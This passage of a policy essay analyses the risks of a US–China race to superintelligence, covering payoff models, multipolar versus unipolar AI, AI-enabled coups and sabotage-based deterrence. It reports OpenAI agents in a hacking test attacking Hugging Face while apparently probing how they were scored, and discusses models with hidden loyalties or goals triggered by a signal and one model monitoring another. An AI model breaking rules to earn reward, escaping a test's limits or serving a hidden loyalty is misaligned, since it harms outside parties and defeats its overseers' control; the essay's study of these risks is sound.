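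Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, address several of these omissions. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that a race is self-defeating under these assumptions for three reasons.

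**War.** If superintelligence could disarm China, Beijing would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. In one war game, the countries that had fallen behind regularly turned to military force. America could escape this danger if China didn't understand what was happening, but then there would be no rival to race against. America could also try to keep the project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it still expected to win, but in so close a race America would have no time to spare for safety. America gains no lead if China can steal the technology, but preventing theft gives China more reason to attack.

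An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. To give a decisive advantage, the AI would have to improve so fast that other countries could not keep up, which would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it.

**Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over other Americans that America would have over China. A race would make this worse because the project would have to be fast and secret, so the public could not influence how it was run.

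Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does. Supporters of racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates that view with the numbers in the first row below. The second row has Katzke and Futerman's.

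| One side's payoff | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. In the trust dilemma, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is never better, whatever the value of *p*.

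The low figure of 11 percent depends on Katzke and Futerman's view that winning alone would be worth little because of the danger of war and loss of control. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be at least 50 percent sure that the other would hold back. If a government thought it could win without a war and keep control afterwards, it might value winning alone above mutual restraint, in which case the trap would disappear. The argument therefore depends on how dangerous a lone project would be, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

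They do give an example of how a government might reason. Suppose the US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers losing control and China building superintelligence equally bad, it will build. It would hold back if an agreement brought the chance of China building it below 10 percent, so inspections would not have to be perfect. It would also hold back more readily if it thought extinction from losing control was worse than defeat by China. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view when discussing whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

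Their optimism about inspections is less convincing. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but the companies closest to building such systems sell their models to the public and train them in commercial data centres. Inspectors could spot a large data centre in satellite images without knowing what was running inside it.

The argument also applies only to a race for a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say that America can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and Trump's plan to sell American AI around the world is mostly an attempt to do that. Their argument applies fully to Aschenbrenner's plan, and to Amodei's to the extent that he wants American AI to build its own successors and pull away.

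### Being overtaken, fighting a war, losing control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race is against the interests of the likely winner too. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- A misaligned AI takes over.
- Someone uses an obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A country goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes damage one part of society after another until the whole breaks down.
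- People hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back.

Someone who rejects one of these risks can still believe in the others. Even modest risks add up. If each of the five had a 5 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. They are probably not fully independent, though, because war and world domination, for instance, both become less likely if AGI gives no decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would give one.

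They concede that a country may be right to race if its opponent is certain to race. But they think this is never certain, and that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race.

Two of the dangers that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes are familiar from earlier arms races. At most one country can win, and it might not be the one that started the race. America could provoke an all-out Chinese effort and then lose to it. If China is not yet making such an effort, as some evidence suggests, America has more to lose by starting the race.

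The second danger is war. A race would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker country might let computers decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system was a step in that direction. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger. Either might also have suffered a cyberattack without knowing it. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would deliberately start a war to stop a rival's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both China and the United States have nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Rendall and colleagues think this could change if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

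Loss of control is the new danger. A race leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for countries to cooperate on it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate difficult, and the least careful developer may finish first. A survey in 2020 found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed concerns about safety. Rendall and colleagues note that 40 percent of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least an even chance that AI systems would be seeking power by 2043. The 2023 survey shows how widespread the worry is, but researchers have no reliable way to calculate such a probability.

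Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an American government would use part of its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner's plan requires. They see little sign that the Trump administration intends to. OpenAI's record is a similar reason for doubt. The company promised to use 20 percent of its computing power to learn how to control superintelligence, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it did not keep the promise. It closed the team responsible for this work in 2024.

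### If only one side slows down

Supporters of racing reply that if the more careful side holds back, a less careful one will take the lead. When thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

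The models support part of this reply. In the 2013 example with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, if the leader insists on complete safety, its rival overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.7. The probability of disaster is then about 30 percent, compared with 70 percent if the leader races. With a gap of 0.6, however, insisting on complete safety raises the probability from 40 percent to about 60 percent, because the rival has to give up so much safety to overtake the leader.

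In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint by one side always reduces the risk of disaster, because a racing state runs the same 15 percent risk however far behind it starts. In the case they call "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears disaster, but its rival races because it sees a chance to overtake. Suppose that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides raced, and that a disaster would be twice as bad as a safe victory is good. If the leader pauses, the rival's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 percent, and the chance of disaster falls from 15 to about 6 percent.

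In both models, a leader that slows down alone makes its rival more likely to win. Slowing down makes a disaster more likely only if the rival cuts more corners than the leader would have cut in a race. This can happen if the rival is far behind or does not believe in the danger. Otherwise slowing down lowers the risk of disaster, and a country that still refuses to do it must think the rival's victory bad enough to justify the extra danger.

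Chinese laboratories publish fewer safety tests than American ones, but their government regulates AI more heavily. Neither fact is much evidence of how a Chinese company would handle an AI it could no longer control.

Supporters of racing also argue, as Amodei did in 2023, that safety research needs powerful models, so slowing down would delay it too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who present this argument before criticising the race, add that strong models may be able to do some of the research themselves. If so, the months a leader gains are worth less than the calculations above assume. But this is a reason to use the strongest existing models for safety research, which a laboratory could do without hurrying to build the next one.

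A country can share some safety research without giving up an advantage. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, America gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing good AI safety methods would help in a similar way, since they would reduce the delay that precautions cause for whichever country was ahead. However, some research on control also makes AI more useful, and a government might hesitate to share that part.

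### Does the leader control its own systems?

The case for winning first depends on the leader being able to control what it builds. The attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite both investigations as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn the rewards they are trained to seek.

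People could still stop the agents, so the incident was not a full loss of control. It also does not prove that competition was to blame, since a company without rivals could make mistakes in a test too. But it happened at one of the leading American laboratories, and the argument for dominance depends on those laboratories being the careful ones.

It also exposes a weakness in the models, which assume that every team knows how safe its AI is. OpenAI wrongly believed that its test was contained. A company that overestimates the safety of its AI may use only a small part of its lead on precautions, even when it could use much more without falling behind.

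## Is one dominant power safer than several?

Developers can be wrong about how safe their AI is, so it matters whether the world depends on one system or several. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss this in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They tentatively conclude that several systems would be safer.

Their paper is about AI systems rather than countries. They define AGI as a system that makes plans, seeks power and improves itself. They call the outcome unipolar if one such system defeats all the others, whichever country built it, and multipolar if many survive.

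### One aligned system in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one system defeats the rest, the winner has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, whereas if many survive, about a tenth of them will be. They prefer that many survive, because people would then have powerful allies and could join a coalition, as small states do.

The odds look better even with a small population. If ten independent systems each have a 90 percent chance of being misaligned, the chance that all of them are misaligned is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65 percent.

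But one friendly system may be unable to protect anyone from nine hostile ones. The next table shows how the chance of a good outcome depends on the number of aligned systems needed. With a single system, the chance is always 10 percent.

| Aligned systems needed, out of ten | Chance of having that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

If each AI system has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, ten systems are safer than one when two aligned systems are enough for safety, but more dangerous when three are needed. Adding more systems makes the aligned share more predictable but doesn't raise its expected value. Among 100 systems, there is a 98 percent chance that at least five are aligned and a 0.2 percent chance that at least twenty are. Nobody knows what share would be enough.

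The 65 percent figure also assumes that the systems succeed or fail independently. But leading companies use similar training methods, hire each other's researchers and sometimes train on each other's outputs. If nobody has an alignment method that works, all ten systems will fail. If there is an 80 percent chance that the systems all succeed or all fail, and a 20 percent chance that they are independent, the chance of at least one aligned system is only about 21 percent.

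A Chinese model distilled from an American one may inherit its flaws, so having two great powers does not guarantee that their AI systems are independent. Five laboratories in one country could produce more independent systems if they used very different methods.

Competition may also change the 10 percent chance of alignment. In the 2013 race model, adding teams usually made the winner less careful. If one developer with a long lead could raise its chance of alignment to 70 percent, it would be a better bet than ten hurried developers with 10 percent each. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also note that rival systems might fight a long war and kill human bystanders. They accept that if such wars were likely enough, gambling once on a single system could be safer.

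### Ten holders and one catastrophe

AI that obeys its owner is dangerous if the owner wants to do harm. The risk therefore depends on how many owners there are, whether they are states, companies or individuals.

The usual argument against letting powerful AI spread is that the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of holders. If each holder independently has a 2 percent chance of using AI to cause a global catastrophe, the total risk is 2 percent with one holder, about 18 percent with ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and about 87 percent with a hundred.

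The 65 percent and the 18 percent both depend on an assumption about what a single system or person can do. Having more systems is safer if one good system can protect everybody, but having more holders is more dangerous if one bad holder can harm everybody. If defences stopped nine out of ten attempts, the risk from each holder would fall to 0.2 percent, and ten holders together would be about as safe as one holder facing no defences.

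The comparison also assumes that a monopolist is no more dangerous than any other holder. Someone with no rivals doesn't have to fear retaliation, and might be much more willing to use force. If that raised the monopolist's chance of causing a catastrophe from 2 percent to 20 percent, one holder would be slightly more dangerous than ten at 2 percent each. The kind of catastrophe would probably differ too. A terrorist attack with an engineered virus is more likely with many holders, and tyranny is more likely with one.

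### Whether attack is easier than defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how one AGI might eliminate another. The leader starts preparing an attack as soon as it can. The follower reaches the same stage after a lag *L*, then needs a time *D* to prepare its defence. If the attack takes a time *A* to prepare, the leader wins when *A* < *L* + *D*. The time the systems take to become capable of fighting doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

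If the follower is about 60 days behind the leader, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, the leader is almost certain to win. If the lag is 15 days, the attack takes 30 and the defence still takes 3, the follower is usually ready after 18 days, and the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defences, and that the lag may well be longer than the time an attack takes. Either would be enough for the leader to win, so the outcome they consider safer could be hard to achieve.

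A shorter lag would help, but Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a long American lead. A long lead may improve the chance that the leading system is aligned, but it also makes it more likely that everything depends on that system.

The model is less suited to countries because China, unlike a newly built AI system, already has nuclear weapons and would not have to wait for its own AGI to design a defence. If China had no other defence, America's lead of about seven months would be enough for any attack that took less time than that to prepare.

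In hacking, whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage depends on how much each side invests. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find one at random, there is a 99 percent chance that the attacker's flaw is still open. If the defender finds and fixes 99, an attacker who finds ten has only a 10 percent chance of getting in. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research by Garfinkel and Dafoe suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but that defenders may have it when both invest a lot.

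*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by a writer affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard, predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. AI makes bugs cheaper to fix, and it could give a hospital or town hall the equivalent of a full-time security team. Attackers may still gain at first if they adopt the new tools sooner.

The writer is less sure about biological weapons. Besides advice, an attacker needs materials and equipment, which many people might be able to get. Early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA would help defenders. Because open-weight models keep improving, the writer expects models' refusals to answer dangerous questions to allow time to build these defences, but not to replace them.

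People who want to restrict powerful AI reply that defenders must be ready for every cheap weapon, including those not yet invented, while an attacker needs only one that works. This is a good reason to keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading widely, but doing so does not require a monopoly. The United States and the Soviet Union limited the spread of nuclear weapons even though neither had a monopoly on them.

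### What several powers can correct

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a Foresight Institute essay, argues more broadly for having several powers. The institute funds decentralised technology, so it has a stake in the answer. The essay considers arrangements ranging from a single superintelligence under a world authority to a network of many people, institutions and AI systems, and objects mainly to the single superintelligence.

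If there were only one AI organisation, an accident or theft there could affect everyone, and fewer outsiders would be testing its systems for deception. Ambitious people would fight to control it, and the most ruthless might win. Rival countries might attack before its AI was finished. One set of values could also become permanent, even if much of the world rejected it.

The essay's clearest example of spreading risk is seL4, the core of an operating system. It gives each software component access only to what it needs, so a hacker who breaks into one cannot easily take over the rest. Autonomous machines that used seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This is an argument about how to build AI systems, and a single dominant country could follow it.

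The essay also claims that unipolar government has historically been associated with totalitarianism and genocide. Such regimes monopolized power inside their own countries, usually in a world with several great powers. Their record is a reason not to let one person or party control AI, but it is not evidence that two superpowers are safer than one.

Having several systems would also let people learn from mistakes. A system that has defeated every rival must be aligned on the first attempt, because nobody could replace it. If no system is that powerful, developers can study how one fails and improve the next one. Most progress in making chatbots safer has come this way. In 2015, researchers could hardly have worked out how to align a model like GPT-4, because they did not know what such a model would look like.

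Weaker powers can also combine against a stronger one. If the leader has 40 percent of the world's compute and three rivals have 20 percent each, it can outmatch any one of them but not all three. This check is weak between countries at the moment, because America has more high-end compute than the rest of the world combined. It works better between companies, because America's high-end compute is divided among several firms.

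### How competition can undo alignment

AI systems that start out well aligned may not stay influential. Two groups of AI systems might begin with equal resources. One reinvests everything and doubles in size every year. The other spends a tenth of its growth on helping people, so it grows by 90 percent a year. After 45 years, the first group would be about ten times as large as the second. Competition would have shifted most power to the systems that did nothing for people, even though no system's goals had changed.

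Laws could require every system to contribute to supporting people, but somebody would have to enforce them on all competitors. Countries would have the same problem if one taxed its AI companies to support its citizens and another did not. Competition would keep eroding this support after the race to build AGI ended, whereas the pressure to cut safety work applies mainly during the race. A single dominant power would face much less of both pressures, although it might still choose to do nothing for people.

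Another danger of having many powers is a "multipolar trap", in which each follows its own interest and all end up worse off. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI could help people escape such traps. A personal AI could search for useful deals and negotiate them with little effort. Open-source agents that can read each other's code might also trust each other more than people can.

Better cooperation is not always good for humans, though. AI systems that can make reliable agreements might divide power among themselves and ignore everyone else. If they did, having ten systems would provide no more of a check on power than having one.

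*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* gives a reason to think that this has not happened yet. The writer believes that today's models mostly fail by misunderstanding a task or going about it the wrong way, and do not secretly work towards an unrelated goal. If so, one model can monitor another with little danger that both will follow the same hidden plan. Developers could even use a stronger model to watch a weaker one. The writer admits that more capable models may start to scheme and that this would be hard to detect.

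The attack on Hugging Face is a partial warning. It suggests that agents that share a model or training method may make the same mistake without any secret agreement.

### Should the winner stop?

Some people expect one country or coalition to gain control eventually, because they doubt that hostile powers with ever better weapons can stay evenly matched forever. They would prefer an agreement to pause AI development much sooner, but if one side does gain control, they propose that it then stop building stronger AI. Once it can prevent everyone else from building superintelligence, they argue, it no longer has to hurry to stay ahead. It could use its existing AI only to keep the peace, and wait decades or even a century before going further.

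This would require less of the AI than Aschenbrenner's plan does. Stopping others from building dangerous weapons is a fairly narrow job, while an AI that designs its own successors must keep its values intact through changes no human can follow. People would still have to trust the peacekeeping AI with a great deal, because if it could overrule any government that tried to leave the agreement, humans might be unable to stop it when it made a mistake.

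The proposal also relies on the winner's restraint. The winner's leaders would have gained power by building AI quickly, and their advisers on AI would probably come from companies that profit from building more of it. A failed prediction from the Cold War is also a reason not to treat a single winner as inevitable. In the early 1950s Bertrand Russell predicted that by 2000 the world would have either a single government or a ruinous war. It had neither, and the Cold War ended without one superpower disarming the other. AI may prove less stable than nuclear weapons, however.

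### From a national lead to rule by a few

Even if the United States won, a few people could end up with the power, rather than the country as a whole. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this might happen. Its argument concerns the people who control AI, so it applies even if the AI is perfectly obedient.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect others to be loyal too. Forethought thinks advanced AI could make coups more likely there in three ways. Obedient machines could replace people who might refuse orders, which Aschenbrenner also fears. A few people could have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons. And AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command.

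An AI's secret loyalty to one person could pass from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose the head of a company replaces its researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions, and tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model trains its successor to be loyal to him too. Years later, the company supplies the AI for military robots. The government tests this AI carefully but cannot find the hidden loyalty because the government's own AI is weaker. The robots work normally until he orders them to take over.

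Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals until they get a signal. According to Forethought, this deception is still basic and easy to detect, and putting it into a major model would take so much work that other people would probably notice. The danger would grow if AI did the work without other people involved.

Forethought describes four ways in which someone could use military AI to seize power, and proposes safeguards against each.

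| Route | How it would work | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Bad chain of command | Robots put a leader's orders above the law | Several officials must pass on or approve orders |
| Secret loyalty | Robots obey someone who helped to build them | Outside audits, and AI from several suppliers |
| Hacking | A few people with the best hacking AI seize the army's robots | Use that AI to strengthen the army's defences first |
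| Secret build-up | A company's AI designs and builds weapons without human staff | Government oversight of weapons research |

Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out, so a coup that used robots would not have to replace every soldier. A president with exclusive access to very capable AI could also stage a coup without robots, by using the AI to win elections, find weaknesses in the law and single out opponents for prosecution. The checks on American presidents are already under strain.

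Forethought considers the danger of someone seizing power significantly higher if there is only one leading AI project. A crash programme like the one the USCC recommended in 2024 would concentrate compute and limit who knew about the work. Both would help in a race with China, but they would also leave fewer people able to notice or stop a plot. Forethought therefore advises governments not to centralise AI development unless this is needed to reduce other risks. It also warns that if one country dominated all others, whoever seized power there could in effect control the rest of the world.

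### Losing power without a coup

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that power could also become concentrated more gradually. In one of her scenarios, America still holds elections, but the parties use AI from large technology companies to help choose candidates, and the systems favour those the companies like. Nobody has a job, so voters support whoever offers the best state payments. A small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what the public believes.

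She worries mainly because people's labour would lose its value. Today anyone who wants to run Amazon, invade a country or stage a coup needs many others to cooperate. Even poor people can offer or withhold their work. If AI could do all the work, a small group would no longer need other people's cooperation.

Money would also become easier to turn into power. A billionaire cannot quickly hire a million skilled people who work well together, but with advanced AI he could buy more compute and run more copies of the AI, at least until he ran out of chips. Hadshar would not expect this to cause extreme concentration of power if everyone's abilities grew equally, but she thinks rich people and leading companies would get far more of the benefit.

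People might also fail to see what was happening in time to resist. AI could change society too fast for them to follow, and those who gained from the changes could deliberately spread confusion. Hadshar says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its present level. Her argument, like Forethought's, is a forecast based on what much better systems could do.

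*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* is more hopeful about inequality. It argues that if AI made most voters poorer, a democratic government would have to respond. Hadshar's scenario shows the limit of this argument, because the voters in it get money but lose their influence over everything else.

### Who would keep the leader's power in check?

Forethought wants developers to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or insert secret loyalties. It also wants contracts to limit how governments use AI. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* objects to relying on a model's character to prevent a power grab, because a model running on a closed military network may know little about what is happening outside, and soldiers need it to follow predictable rules. It also argues that it would be undemocratic for companies to build models that leak secrets whenever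 the models judge it right.

These positions are closer than they look, since a model can refuse an illegal order without deciding to publish state secrets. Forethought also hopes that a government will be unable to change a supplier's terms on its own, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that even modest limits could be hard to keep.

The essay instead proposes giving the people who oversee the government their own strong AI. An AI auditor could read far more documents than a human investigator, and officials could let it see secret material because they could erase its memory afterwards. Congress and the courts have been slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they would have to catch up. The essay also calls for journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models.

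America could stay ahead of China while buying military AI from several companies and giving Congress access to the same models as the president. Doing so would slow it down somewhat, and each additional office with access to a secret system would give China another place to steal it from.

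## The proposal to deter dominance by threat of sabotage

Rivals could also stop a country from dominating by threatening to wreck its AI projects before they succeed. "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is built around this idea and is the most developed proposal for a stable balance between AI powers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang, then head of Scale AI, had recently bought the advertisement urging Trump to win "the AI War". The three call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

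### Why a state would attack a data centre

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, like Katzke and Futerman, expect a country to attack a rival's project if it fears that the rival's superintelligence could disarm it. The country would have a second reason to attack if it feared that the rival would lose control of the system, because that would endanger every country. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that promises would reassure rivals. Russia, for example, would not feel safe because Washington said it would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

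The threat of sabotage is supposed to produce a bargain, which *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) describes before criticising it. The reasoning is that China would rather risk war than live under American domination, and America would rather slow down than fight China, so both countries would accept limits on AI and neither would get a monopoly.

A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could go through several steps:

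1. Spy on the project to find out how far it has got.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for instance by degrading a training run.
3. Openly attack its computers or power supply by hacking.
4. Bomb its data centres.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting with small attacks gives the other government a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether it needs to escalate.

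Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would work because AI projects are exposed. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to keep their projects exposed, discuss which activities would provoke an attack, and gradually add inspections. Either side could then enforce an agreement to limit AI by disabling the other's project if it cheated.

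They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", their name for recursive self-improvement with no human researchers involved, as distinct from today's research, in which AI helps people. They worry that a recursion could turn a short lead into an enormous one. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every month instead of every four months, a seven-month lead would mean handling tasks 128 times as long, rather than about 3.4 times. Wildeford and Delaney object that China is too close behind for America to dominate it, but that is reassuring only while progress stays near its present speed.

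### Competing without pulling away

Deterrence is one of three parts of "Superintelligence Strategy". Another is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue groups. Governments would track advanced chips, laboratories would protect their models' parameters from thieves, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. The United States and China could both want nonproliferation.

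The third part is competitiveness. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the United States to use more AI in its economy and armed forces and to make more of its chips at home. Much of this is compatible with a balance of power, since a country can buy drones or automate its offices without trying to build superintelligence. But the data centres that run business software can also run automated AI research. The more data centres a country has, the faster it could switch from ordinary competition to a bid for monopoly.

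Nonproliferation causes a similar problem, because security that keeps out terrorists also keeps out Chinese spies. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper suggests that stealing a rival's model is a mild form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap without destroying anything. If China could no longer steal from American laboratories, it would know less about their work and would have only more violent ways to stop them.

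America could follow all three parts at once if it stayed ahead by a margin that China could tolerate. Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead might well exceed that margin, as might the "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance Trump has called for.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. They judge that MAIM fails four and may fail the other three. The table covers the most important differences.

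| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Threat to sabotage AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger | Satellites and radar detect a missile launch | AI takes over research gradually, inside private companies |
| Known ability to respond | Enough warheads would survive to destroy the attacker's cities | Nobody has tried it, and it may only delay the project |
| Credible threat | The state answers an attack on itself | The state attacks a nuclear power that has not attacked it |
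| Time to act | Minutes, with forces always on alert | Somewhere between days and years |

**The trigger.** *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that AI speeds up research gradually. A country could approach fully automating research in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. General models make this harder to prevent, because a model built to program better also becomes better at AI research. Developers can also make a model much more capable after its main training by connecting it to new tools.

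The trigger has probably become harder to recognise since the paper came out, even though the trend towards it is now obvious. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in the use of AI programmers. Beijing can read such statements, but satellite images would not show when the research no longer involved people. To find out, Beijing would probably need a spy in the company or an inspector with access to its records.

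The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold also doubts that countries can follow each other's progress well enough, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also argue that a trigger need not be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how severe, and nobody has tested that threat by shutting down the American power grid.

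But vagueness affects the two threats differently. A government can avoid American retaliation for a cyberattack by not attacking, whereas one that wants to avoid sabotage of its AI has to decide which of its own companies' normal work might alarm a rival, and it needs that work to stay competitive.

Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to admit inspectors, but without inspectors the state making the threat may not know when to carry it out. That state could instead threaten something easier to find, such as a data centre that does ordinary work, or a target unrelated to AI. This would be blackmail, which governments have good reason to resist.

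Abecassis doubts that sabotage would stop a determined country. Developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites with different equipment and operators, and the operators could switch off the power if they noticed an attack. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, America and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going at a slower pace.

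Delay might help if the two countries spent the extra time on safety. But equal delays would leave the leader ahead, and the attacks would give each side more reason to keep its research secret.

**Credibility.** Wildeford and Delaney cite America's 2018 nuclear policy, which allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use almost the same American threat to show that vague warnings can deter. If they are right about that, America's warnings might also deter China from attacking American data centres.

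MAIM's proponents have a better answer on attribution. Nuclear deterrence requires the victim to know whom to punish, but under MAIM a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who did it. However, the victim of sabotage may still want revenge and choose the wrong target. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese state laboratory instead, Beijing might have mistaken an accident for American sabotage before OpenAI knew what had happened. The incident hotline that the two governments arranged in September would help only if Beijing believed what Washington said.

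Abecassis thinks a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before a foreign government noticed it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months or years. If it proved too fast, they would use the inspections to enforce an earlier limit. That is a reasonable fallback, but the inspectors would have to be in place before anyone knew how fast a recursion was.

### What a country risks by trying

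*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that MAIM gives a country little reason to hold back, because the country would lose about as much by giving up its project voluntarily as by continuing and having a rival destroy it.

If the project costs 1 unit, success is worth *V* units, and sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, a government that cares only about the average outcome will continue when (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than 1. To deter it, sabotage has to work more than 90 percent of the time when success is worth 10 times the cost, and more than 99 percent of the time when success is worth 100 times the cost. A government might think world domination, or escape from it, is worth far more than 100 times the cost.

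Sabotage that worked half the time could still deter the government if the government also faced other losses. With *V* at 100, those losses would have to exceed 49 times the cost of the project. Strategists call it deterrence by denial when the threat is that the attempt will probably fail, and deterrence by punishment when the threat is of other losses. Abecassis argues that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to a wider war. He concedes that cautious leaders might give up sooner than the averages suggest, since they would be risking a huge investment and a war for an uncertain prize.

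Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to continue. That government would have to spend money on protecting its data centres that it could have spent on research. It might choose safer methods than a recursion to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused inspections after several warnings, its rivals would know more about its intentions. These are real benefits, but they amount to slowing a race and learning who is in it, whereas MAIM was proposed as a way to prevent a monopoly.

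Rehman and colleagues also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, so sabotage would be self-defence. They suggest that such a bid could count as an act of war. Most governments now treat training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They compare the shift to that over mutual assured destruction, which people in 1930 would have found absurd.

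Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States refuses the bargain, hides and hardens its AI projects, and threatens massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. It would also preserve the hope of using an American victory to make the world more democratic, which MAIM would give up. People who trust American power will see giving up that hope as a serious loss, while those who want neither country to rule will see it as the purpose of the agreement.

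### Which side is more likely to attack

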